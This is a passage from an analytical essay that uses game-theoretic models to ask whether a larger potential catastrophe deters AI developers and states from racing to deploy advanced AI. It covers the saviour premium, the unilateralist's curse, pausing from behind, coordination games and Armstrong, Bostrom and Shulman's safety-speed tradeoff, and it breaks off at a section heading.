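Tan argues that races with shared catastrophe risk are not comparable to the Cold War, which is where many people get their intuition about shared catastrophe. During the Cold War, the prospect of mutual destruction seems to have held both sides back. A country considering a nuclear first strike has to fear retaliation if the strike leaves enemy weapons intact, but it can avoid that loss by not striking.

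Let q be the chance that a first strike disables the enemy's arsenal. Striking is worth qV − (1 − q)D − I, and holding back is worth 0, because the standoff continues. The prize has to reach

V = (I + (1 − q)D)/q

before striking is worthwhile. With q = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, this is 122.2, and it rises to 1,122 if D is ten times as large. An enemy with well-protected weapons reduces q and raises the threshold much further, to 9,100 at q = 0.1. Deterrence works here because the side that holds back escapes the loss. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, Tan writes that in the AI race mutual destruction is "merely a baseline condition".

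Setting S = 0 in the formula for the break-even threshold gives the nuclear threshold. Only the value of holding back changes, and it depends on the rival's behavior as well as on the technology. Tan assumes that a nuclear rival holds back and that an AI rival deploys. If a country were certain that its enemy was about to strike, it couldn't count on a payoff of 0 from restraint. An AI developer could count on that payoff if it were certain that its rival would also hold back, and it would then deploy only for a prize above 122.2.

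### When one developer is safer

The cancellation also requires both developers to be equally likely to cause ruin. Suppose they aren't, and write p_self for a developer's own chance of deploying safely and p_rival for its rival's. With S = 0, leading is worth p_self·V − (1 − p_self)D − I and following is worth −(1 − p_rival)D. The difference is

p_self·V − I + D(p_self − p_rival).

The first two terms are the ordinary profit from winning. The last term is new, and it makes the decision depend on D again. For a developer whose own chance is 0.9, the results are as follows.

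| Rival's chance of safe deployment | Leading | Following | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −65 | −200 | 135 |
| 0.90 | −65 | −100 | 35 |
| 0.935 | −65 | −65 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −65 | −50 | −15 |

If the rival is at 0.95, the developer does better by letting it go first. Waiting is again a hedge, even though the rival is sure to deploy and will take the whole prize. Waiting becomes the better choice once the rival is more than 3.5 percentage points safer than the developer, because 3.5% of 1000 equals the 35 that the developer would gain by leading.

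In general, the switch comes at a safety gap of (p_self·V − I)/D, which shrinks as the catastrophe gets larger. With D = 10,000, a rival only 0.35 points safer is worth waiting for. The claim that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter therefore holds only if the chances of ruin are exactly equal. If they differ at all, a large enough D makes the difference matter more than the prize.

Unequal safety might settle who deploys first, provided the developers agreed on how safe each of them was. If their chances of deploying safely were 0.9 and 0.95, the less safe developer would gain 15 by following and the safer one would gain 87.5 by leading, so both would want the safer one to go first. Deployment would still be bad, worth −12.5 to the leader and −50 to the follower, but much less bad than if the less safe developer led. However, nobody knows how to measure the safety of an advanced AI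 system to within a few percentage points, let alone a third of one, so each developer has to rely on its own judgment of itself and its rival.

### The saviour premium

Tan calls the term D(p_self − p_rival) the *saviour premium* when it is positive. It is the extra reason to deploy first that comes from believing that the rival would be more dangerous. The preemption threshold falls to

(I − D(p_self − p_rival))/p_self.

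For a developer that puts itself at 0.9 and its rival at 0.8, this threshold is −100. The negative value means that the developer would deploy even if winning brought no prize, because it expects to lose 110 if it leads and 200 if it follows. The threshold also falls as D rises, so among developers that think they are safer than their rivals, those that fear the catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

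Two developers can each believe this about the other. If each puts itself at 0.9 and its rival at 0.8, each expects to gain 135 from leading, although at least one must be wrong. Tan suggests that something like this has happened among the leading AI companies, and cites the reasons Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for building advanced AI themselves. Musk, for example, presented xAI as a corrective to competitors whose systems he considered misaligned.

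Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, contains an argument of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed this. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

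A company can have both this motive and an ordinary competitive one, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company with no special concern for safety would have the same reason. In the example with a rival at 0.8, 35 of the gain from leading is profit and 100 is the premium, and both favor the same action.

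Many critics don't accept that the company's motives or record justify the argument. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (November 2026) announced a joint declaration, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories accuse Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". In terms of the formula, they doubt that p_self is as high as the company believes.

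Another reason to doubt it, whatever anyone's motives, is that the relevant p_self is the safety of the system the developer would deploy in time to beat its rival, which may be much lower than its usual standard. If a developer that normally reaches 0.9 has to cut its testing and deploys at 0.8, and the rival would have deployed at 0.85, then leading is worse than following by 20. The saviour argument therefore works only for a developer that can deploy first and still be safer than its rival.

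Beliefs about a rival's progress can be wrong too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. He first resolved to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought German scientists were probably working on a bomb. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), telling his colleagues started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

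### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his coauthors use Rotblat's decision as a possible example of a general problem. Suppose several people could each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the action's value independently and with some error. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the action happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it should. This tendency toward too much action is called the *unilateralist's curse*.

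If F is the distribution of the errors and the true value of the action is V*, a negative number, then the chance that at least one of N people wrongly acts is

1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it rises to 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 58% with five, even if nobody in the group is biased or selfish.

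This curse is a different problem from the saviour premium, although Tan describes the premium as a formal version of it. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because it matters who deploys. The agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model also aren't competing for a prize or trying to act before a rival. In both problems, the party with the most favorable opinion of its own plan is the most likely to act.

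The curse could affect AI developers even without a race. Suppose five developers have technology whose true chance of being safe is 90%, and each deploys only if it expects to gain. With the running numbers, a developer expects to gain only if it estimates the chance of safety to be at least 96.2%. If their estimates err independently, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each has about an 11% chance of deploying by mistake, and the chance that at least one does is about 43%. Developers who rely on the same research and tests will tend to make the same errors, which brings the group's figure back toward 11% but means that all of them may be wrong together.

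Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. A person who notices that they are in this situation can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it, just as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the winner usually having overestimated. In one of their examples, where the true value and the errors vary equally, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. The group can also agree to follow a majority vote or an existing institution. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year.

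Under the first remedy, a developer that thinks it is the safest in the race would trust that belief less, since its rivals probably think the same about themselves. This would work less well on a developer that also wants the prize, because the remedies are for people who already put the common good first. The curse can also work in reverse. When a plan needs everyone to take part, the person with the lowest opinion of it can block it, so a single developer could block a pause that requires all of them to join.

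An obvious objection is that some unilateral acts have done a lot of good. Most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it would be wrong, and a majority vote among them would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be more memorable than failures. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have partly corrected for that deference.

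### Pausing from behind

A developer that is losing the race has a reason to stop even if the leader isn't already safer. If the winner takes everything, the follower's payoff is −(1 − p_rival)D, so when D is 1000, each percentage point of safety the leader adds is worth 10 to the follower. If the leader is hurrying because the follower is close behind, the follower can gain by dropping out and letting the leader slow down.

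Suppose the laggard has a chance c of overtaking the leader, and either of them would deploy at p = 0.9 if the race continued. Racing is worth 35c − 100 to the laggard. If stopping would lead the leader to raise its chance of safety by g, stopping is worth 1000g − 100, so the laggard should stop if g is greater than 0.035c. With a 10% chance of winning, g only has to be greater than about a third of a percentage point.

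*Pause from behind losing heroically*, a forum post, sets out the conditions for this strategy in a race to superintelligence. The laggard must be unable to catch up at current speeds, and the leader must not be about to slow down enough on its own for the laggard to overtake it. The laggard must prefer losing and surviving to an AI takeover. There must also be no reward for coming second, since that would give the laggard a reason to continue. The laggard doesn't have to be sure that the leader will pause in response. Its expected reduction in risk is the chance that the leader pauses multiplied by the reduction if it does.

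For the leader to pause in response, it must be able to tell if the laggard starts again and be confident of staying ahead if both resume. There must also be no breakthrough during the pause that would let the laggard catch up. If these conditions hold, the leader can win at lower risk, though later.

Being far behind helps to make the offer credible, because a laggard with no chance of catching up can't leave and then return to win. In the five-month race between identical developers, each expects to lose about 780 in today's money. If one could leave permanently and the other could be certain of it, the other would wait 11.3 years, as a lone developer would. The one that left would then expect to lose only about 2, although it would give up the prize. But an equal that left could return just before its rival deployed and take the prize, so the rival might not dare to wait.

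OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 Charter, which committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The commitment would typically take effect if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise was stronger than a pause, because OpenAI would have helped the leader, but it applied only to a leader that OpenAI trusted. OpenAI's later statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), doesn't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The new statement says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other developers on safety before going further.

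Trust matters because a laggard may consider the leader's safe victory as bad as ruin, in which case it gains nothing by making that victory safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble on winning. The shared risk then falls when the laggard draws level, because it no longer needs the gamble. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) likewise notes that actors who learn they are far behind may concede, which lowers the risk. Withdrawing to relieve pressure on the leader therefore looks most plausible for a distant laggard that doesn't greatly fear the winner, but that laggard's withdrawal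 would also relieve the least pressure.

The argument also fails if the leader won't use the extra time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pause", which means developing more slowly with no such risk. If a racing leader wins, the risk is 15% whatever the laggard does, so the laggard's pause removes only the risk from its own unlikely victory.

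Their formulas give the leader and the laggard very different thresholds for pausing. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little technological uncertainty, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader prefers to pause, even against a racing laggard, once the harm from a catastrophe is about equal to the value of a safe victory. The laggard won't pause until the harm is almost 17 times that value if the leader is racing, or 3.7 times if the leader has already paused. When the harm is twice the value of a safe victory, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

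Experimental subjects who fall behind also tend to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired about 340 people in races that lasted at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it.

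The effect of the opponent's last move was more robust than the effect of position, which was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after finding no support for their preregistered hypotheses. More importantly, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so a player who was behind had nothing to gain from making the leader safer. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would stop when the leader's failure would ruin them too.

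The forum post's author has since largely abandoned the argument, for reasons that have more to do with AI than with game theory. Progress might be too uneven for anyone to know that a laggard cannot catch up, and a short pause might not give the leader nearly enough time to make its system safe. A laggard might also want something in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that can sometimes sustain itself, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

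## When a larger catastrophe makes waiting worthwhile

The catastrophe counts equally against deploying first and letting the rival deploy first, so it doesn't affect a comparison between the two. But a developer that holds back doesn't know whether its rival will deploy, and if the rival holds back too, there is no catastrophe. Tan's comparison is right once somebody is about to deploy, but a developer deciding whether to deploy first also needs to know how likely its rival is to deploy if the developer itself holds back.

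### How sure a developer must be about its rival

Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the developer holds back, and suppose that mutual waiting is worth 0 to each of them. (This extension of Tan's payoffs is only an illustration, as is the timing condition further on. Neither comes from Tan's paper.) The winner still takes everything. Deploying is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Holding back is worth −q(1 − p)D, because the developer then suffers a catastrophe only if the rival deploys and fails. Deploying is therefore better only if

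q > 1 − (pV − I)/((1 − p)D).

The fraction is the profit from winning divided by the expected loss from ruin. With p = 0.9, V = 50, I = 10 and D = 1,000, it is 35/100, so the developer should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If D is 10,000, the cutoff rises to 96.5%. For a developer that puts q at 0.9, deploying is better than waiting by 25 when D is 1,000 and worse by 65 when D is 10,000.

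A larger catastrophe therefore deters a developer unless the developer is nearly certain that its rival will deploy. At q = 1, the cutoff no longer matters and D cancels. Tan's contrast amounts to setting q = 0 for nuclear weapons and q = 1 for AI.

The cutoff also depends on how safe the technology is. At p = 0.5 and D = 1000, a developer should hold back unless it is at least 97% sure that its rival will deploy. At p = 0.95 the cutoff is 25%, and above about p = 0.96 the developer gains by deploying whatever its rival does.

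All these cutoffs assume that a developer that deploys always preempts its rival. If both try to deploy at once, it is more natural to assume that each has an even chance of deploying first, so each one's expected payoff is the average of the leader's and the follower's payoffs. With D = 1000, the developer's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −100 |
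| Developer deploys | −65 | −82.5 |

The developer gains 65 by holding back if the rival also holds back, and 17.5 by deploying if the rival also deploys, so mutual restraint and racing are both equilibria. Raising D from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the first gain to 965 and leaves the second at 17.5. A larger catastrophe therefore never eliminates the racing equilibrium, but it makes holding back worthwhile even when the rival is more likely to deploy. Now that deploying may fail to forestall the rival, holding back is better as long as q, the chance that the rival deploys, is below 79% for D = 1,000 or 98% for D = 10,000.

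Deploying first might not stop the rival from deploying too. *Claim*, a forum post about two equally capable AI developers, compares the two possibilities. If the first successful developer can immediately control all other AI development, the world runs the risk of catastrophe only once, and racing is always an equilibrium. If both systems come into use and each brings its own risk, racing is an equilibrium only when the risk is low.

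Suppose, in the running example, that both developers deploy and share the prize equally, and that each system has an independent 10% chance of ruining everyone. The chance that both are safe is 81%, so each developer's expected payoff is about −180, compared with −100 if it waits and its rival deploys alone. A developer then does better to wait even if its rival is certain to deploy. So the belief that the winner can shut everyone else out does a lot to sustain the race.

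With two separate risks, there is also a middle range of D, from about 114 to 350, where each developer wants to deploy only if the other doesn't, as in the game of *chicken*. A developer that expects its rival to back down will want to go ahead, so fear of a disaster can encourage one developer to deploy by holding the other back. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find something similar in a bargaining game between two armed parties, where making conflict more damaging doesn't always make it less likely.

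### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

The two gas stations on opposite sides of the road were in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Many people describe the AI race as one too. If they are right, a promise of mutual restraint is worthless, because each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it. In a *coordination game*, each side would keep the promise as long as it expected the other to.

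In the running example, where only the first developer to deploy creates risk, the size of the catastrophe, D, determines which game the developers are in. Above D = 350, it is a coordination game. Between 175 and 350, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone deployer expects a profit but both lose if both try to deploy. Below 175, the developers are better off if both race than if both hold back, so there is no dilemma, and the game is called *Deadlock*.

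Some of the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment faced a game close to Deadlock. Two players who always developed safely could expect 59 each. Two who always developed unsafely could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding the setback. When the maximum risk was 10%, this came to about 61, so the pair did better by both developing unsafely. When the maximum risk was 60%, it came to only 27.

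Abraham and colleagues reduce the matter to two numbers. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with a chance x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country's expected payoffs are

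| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

In the right-hand column, c appears in both rows and cancels, so a country whose rival accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, however dangerous that is. This model therefore also has the cancellation effect. In the left-hand column, c appears only in the lower row, so a country whose rival is going slowly gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is positive and a coordination game if it is negative.

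For example, let A = 50, B = 0 and x = 0.2, so accelerating alone raises a country's payoff by 15 before subtracting c. If c is 10, a lone accelerator gets 30 instead of 25, so both countries race and end up with 15 each. If c is 100, a lone accelerator gets −60, so if both countries are waiting and getting 25 each, neither has a reason to accelerate.

Tan's answer is that the countries in this model haven't started racing yet, whereas the developers in the suicide region have. But this distinction depends on the rival being almost certain to deploy regardless of what the developer does, and being in a race doesn't guarantee that. Even in the middle of a race, a developer that thinks its rival might hold back has to give some weight to the left-hand column.

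The RAND model favors restraint in another way, by assuming that one of the countries is certain to develop AGI even if both go slowly, and that it will then do so without the added danger. The model also assumes that both countries agree about c. If one thinks c is 100 and the other thinks it is 10, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will accelerate too.

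An argument that circulated in August 2026 uses even fewer quantities to reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A developer that builds it alone either wins or ruins everyone. Building alone is worse than not building once the chance of ruin exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from ruin. This threshold is 10% if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, a developer that is sure its rival won't build has no reason to build either. The threshold doesn't depend on the harm from losing or the odds of winning a race, because both matter only if the rival also builds.

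In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough catastrophe can make a state pause even when its rival is certain to race. By their formulas, if two states are equally capable, with little technological uncertainty and no payoff for coming second, racing is the only equilibrium when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. From 1.6 to 8.9 times, the states are in a coordination game, called Trust in the model. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does, an outcome called Safe Harmony.

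Safe Harmony is possible because a state that pauses in this model can still win, and its victory carries no risk of catastrophe. Against a racing rival of equal ability, it wins 18% of the time. Pausing lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the better odds of winning it would get by racing. D doesn't cancel here because the risk depends on who wins. If second place is worth 30% of a safe victory, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

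The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the question without a formal model in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

| Payoff to one side | Nobody races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
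| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing is no better than restraint if the rival holds back but better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. Only the fourth row is a coordination game, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get this result only by assuming that cooperation will bring benefits of its own. That is a strong assumption when the dispute is about whether cooperation is feasible.

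They may not need to assume it. They subtract the dangers only from the outcome in which both sides race, although a lone racer could also ruin everyone. If they subtracted the same amount from every outcome in which somebody races, as Abraham and colleagues do, the game would become a coordination game once that amount exceeded 1, even without the last two steps.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept that mutual restraint would be stable and still doubt that it will happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fairly set out their case, which has four premises: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other country is racing or will be. Supporters add that the benefits of safe AGI are worth having early, and that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and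 to help with the research. They also argue that if AI comes to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

The fear of a rival has some basis. Roussel and colleagues report that shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, critics pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop it, backed by more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay that presents the work of Roussel and colleagues to general readers, grants that this logic describes many arms races correctly, but objects that it assumes the harm from losing control of the technology would be smaller than the benefit of winning.

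The harm from losing also deserves more weight than the running example gives it, since a follower there gets nothing but isn't made worse off. Suppose that a rival's safe victory would cost the follower Z, through lost independence, for example. The cutoff for q becomes

[(1 − p)D − (pV − I)]/[(1 − p)D + pZ].

With D = 1000, setting Z to 100 lowers the cutoff from 65% to 34%. If losing is as bad as ruin, so that Z is also 1000, a developer should deploy once it sees a 6.5% chance that its rival will. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, as the August argument says, but it requires extraordinary trust. Raising D to 10,000 brings the cutoff back up to 51%. Much of the disagreement about racing may therefore be about how bad losing would be compared with ruin.

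Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that losing the race would be so bad. A winner might need to be far ahead to dominate the others, and big leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal a finished model or sabotage work on the next one. They also dispute the claim that safety research depends on rapid progress, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to work with each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous behavior are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when its system fails one.

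Their other reply is that q isn't fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so believing that a race is inevitable can bring one about. In 2025 they didn't think a full race was under way, and they cited Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no public evidence that China was in one. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does, a case they consider unrealistic.

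Even a small chance of facing a rival that always races can lead players who would rather not race to do so. In Baliga and Sjöström (2004), *Arms Races and Negotiations*, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that either will arm regardless, and neither knows the other's type. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which both are certain to arm.

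A made-up example shows how the fear spreads. Suppose that 5% of developers always deploy and that the others' cutoffs for q are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every developer knows that its rival is at least 5% likely to deploy, so those with cutoffs below 5% deploy too, which brings the total to almost 10%. Developers with cutoffs below that total then deploy as well, and so on until everyone deploys. If all the others' cutoffs were above 50%, the process would never start. A larger catastrophe helps prevent this by raising the cutoffs of everyone who takes it seriously.

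Baliga and Sjöström show that if the always-arming type is rare enough, letting the players exchange nonbinding messages before they choose creates an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens.

### A rival that could deploy at any moment

A single chance q doesn't distinguish a rival that might deploy next week from one that might deploy in five years. Suppose instead that the rival deploys at a constant hazard rate h. If h is 1 a year, the rival takes a year on average to deploy. Both developers' technology becomes safer at the same speed, with p(T) = 1 − e^(−0.5T), and the discount rate r is 0.05, as in the earlier example with a single developer.

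Consider a developer that is thinking of waiting a little longer. As before, each bit of probability that moves from ruin to safety is worth V + D, so waiting gains p'(V + D) per unit of time. The rival may deploy in the meantime, at rate h. If it does, the developer becomes the follower instead of the leader and loses the difference between those two payoffs, which is pV − I. The developer also receives its own payoff later. At the best date, the gain and the costs are equal:

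p'(V + D) = h(pV − I) + r[pV − (1 − p)D − I].

D has canceled from the term that contains h, for the same reason as in Tan's model. But it is still on the left side, where it makes each improvement in safety more valuable. Writing m for the rate of learning, 0.5, the solution is

T* = (1/m) × ln[((m + r)(V + D) + hV)/((h + r)(V − I))].

| Rival's hazard rate, h | Average time until the rival deploys | Best date if D = 0 | D = 1000 | D = 10,000 |
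|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 5.2 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 2.6 years | 8.1 years | 12.6 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.2 years | 5.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 5.4 years |
| without limit | at once | 0.45 years | 0.45 years | 0.45 years |

A developer that expects its rival to deploy in about a year should still plan to wait 5.4 years, or 9.8 if the catastrophe is ten times as large. The chance that the rival holds off for 5.4 years is less than half a percent, so the developer will rarely wait that long. But waiting is the better choice for as long as the rival hasn't deployed. After one year, further research is worth about 318 a year to the developer, while its expected loss from being beaten to the prize is only about 10 a year.

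The last row of the table shows the cancellation effect. As h grows, the term containing it dominates the others, and the condition reduces to pV = I. The developer then deploys after about five months, as in the ordinary preemption race, whatever the size of D. Tan's result is therefore the limiting case in which the rival will deploy in the next instant. For any finite h, a larger catastrophe lengthens the wait.

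### When undercutting unravels restraint

However, a rational rival doesn't deploy at random. With D = 1000, even a developer with no competitors would deploy after 11.3 years, so each of the two developers knows that the other will deploy by then. Each then tries to deploy just before the other, as in the ordinary preemption race, and this moves deployment from 11.3 years back to five months. The restraint that seemed stable in the payoff table therefore doesn't last.

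This argument is valid, but it assumes that a developer can deploy ahead of its rival by as little time as it likes, and so gain the whole prize while giving up almost no safety. Suppose instead that developers can deploy only on certain dates, such as the first of each month, and that each has an even chance of being first if both choose the same date. To undercut a rival that plans to deploy next month, a developer must deploy this month, with a month's less safety research. Doing so raises its chance of coming first from one half to certainty. Early on, when research is reducing risk quickly, a month of research is worth more than half the prize, so undercutting leaves the developer worse off.

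| Time between possible deployment dates | How long restraint can last if D = 1000 | If D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| One week | 1.2 years | 3.7 years |
| One month | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| Three months | 4.1 years | 8.3 years |

Both developers can wait for years even though they know throughout that a race is coming, and they can wait longer when the catastrophe is larger. But racing from the fifth month on is also an equilibrium in every row, so waiting still requires them to trust each other. Even the longest of these waits is much shorter than a lone developer's.

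The argument also depends on having an end point to work back from. If research could never raise p above 0.9, deploying alone would always be worth −65, and there would be no date by which either developer was certain to deploy. Both could then hold back indefinitely.

Abraham and colleagues discuss a similar condition for countries that choose their pace each round. If the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and know which round is the last, they will both accelerate in that round. Holding back in the round before can't change that, so they accelerate then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. But if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, each country can threaten to accelerate in every later round once the other does.

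In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with c = 10, a country that accelerated first would gain 15 if AGI arrived in that round. It would also set off a race that would reduce its payoff by 10 whenever AGI arrived. If both paces are equally profitable until AGI arrives, their formula implies that breaking the agreement benefits a country only if AGI is more than two thirds likely to arrive in a single round. Restraint is harder to sustain if accelerating also earns more before then, as it probably would for a company that sells each new model. The threat of a race has no effect if the other country can't see that its rival has sped up.

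Backward reasoning can even lead to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop development permanently and keep earning money from the technology they already have. Once the danger is high enough, a firm that is the last one still developing would rather stop too. Each firm therefore knows that its rival will follow if it stops, and neither continues past that point. The outcome differs from Tan's largely because a firm may be willing to stop first if it keeps its existing business, but not if it would lose everything to the winner.

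Tan expects close monitoring to help early in a race and cause trouble late. While inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from being able to deploy, q is close to 0 and a developer can take its time. When they report that the rival is almost ready, q rises toward 1, and a developer that is behind may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything. The value of q at which this happens depends on D. In the simplest version of the running example, a report that made the rival's deployment 90% likely would trigger unsafe deployment if D were 1000, but not if it were 10,000.

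## Trading safety for speed during the race

A developer in a race chooses both when to deploy and how carefully to work, for instance how long to test its system and how many engineers to assign to safety. If it cuts corners, it is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents what appears to be the first formal model of the tradeoff between safety and speed in AI development. Several teams compete to build the first powerful system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

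Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward the others. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When μ is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions.

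### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams are racing, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level s, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is less likely to work, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e). With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

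A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(1 + e). A capable team can be careful because it will probably win anyway.

If both teams know both capabilities, the capability gap, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the weaker team must choose a level just below s − Δ. It then gets about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

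| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if neither knows anything | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 20% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Two strong teams that learn they are nearly equal drop almost all their precautions. If one learns that it is far ahead, it can slow down.

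The averages change with the conditions of the race. Each row below changes one number from the example.

| | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

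### A larger catastrophe means less enmity

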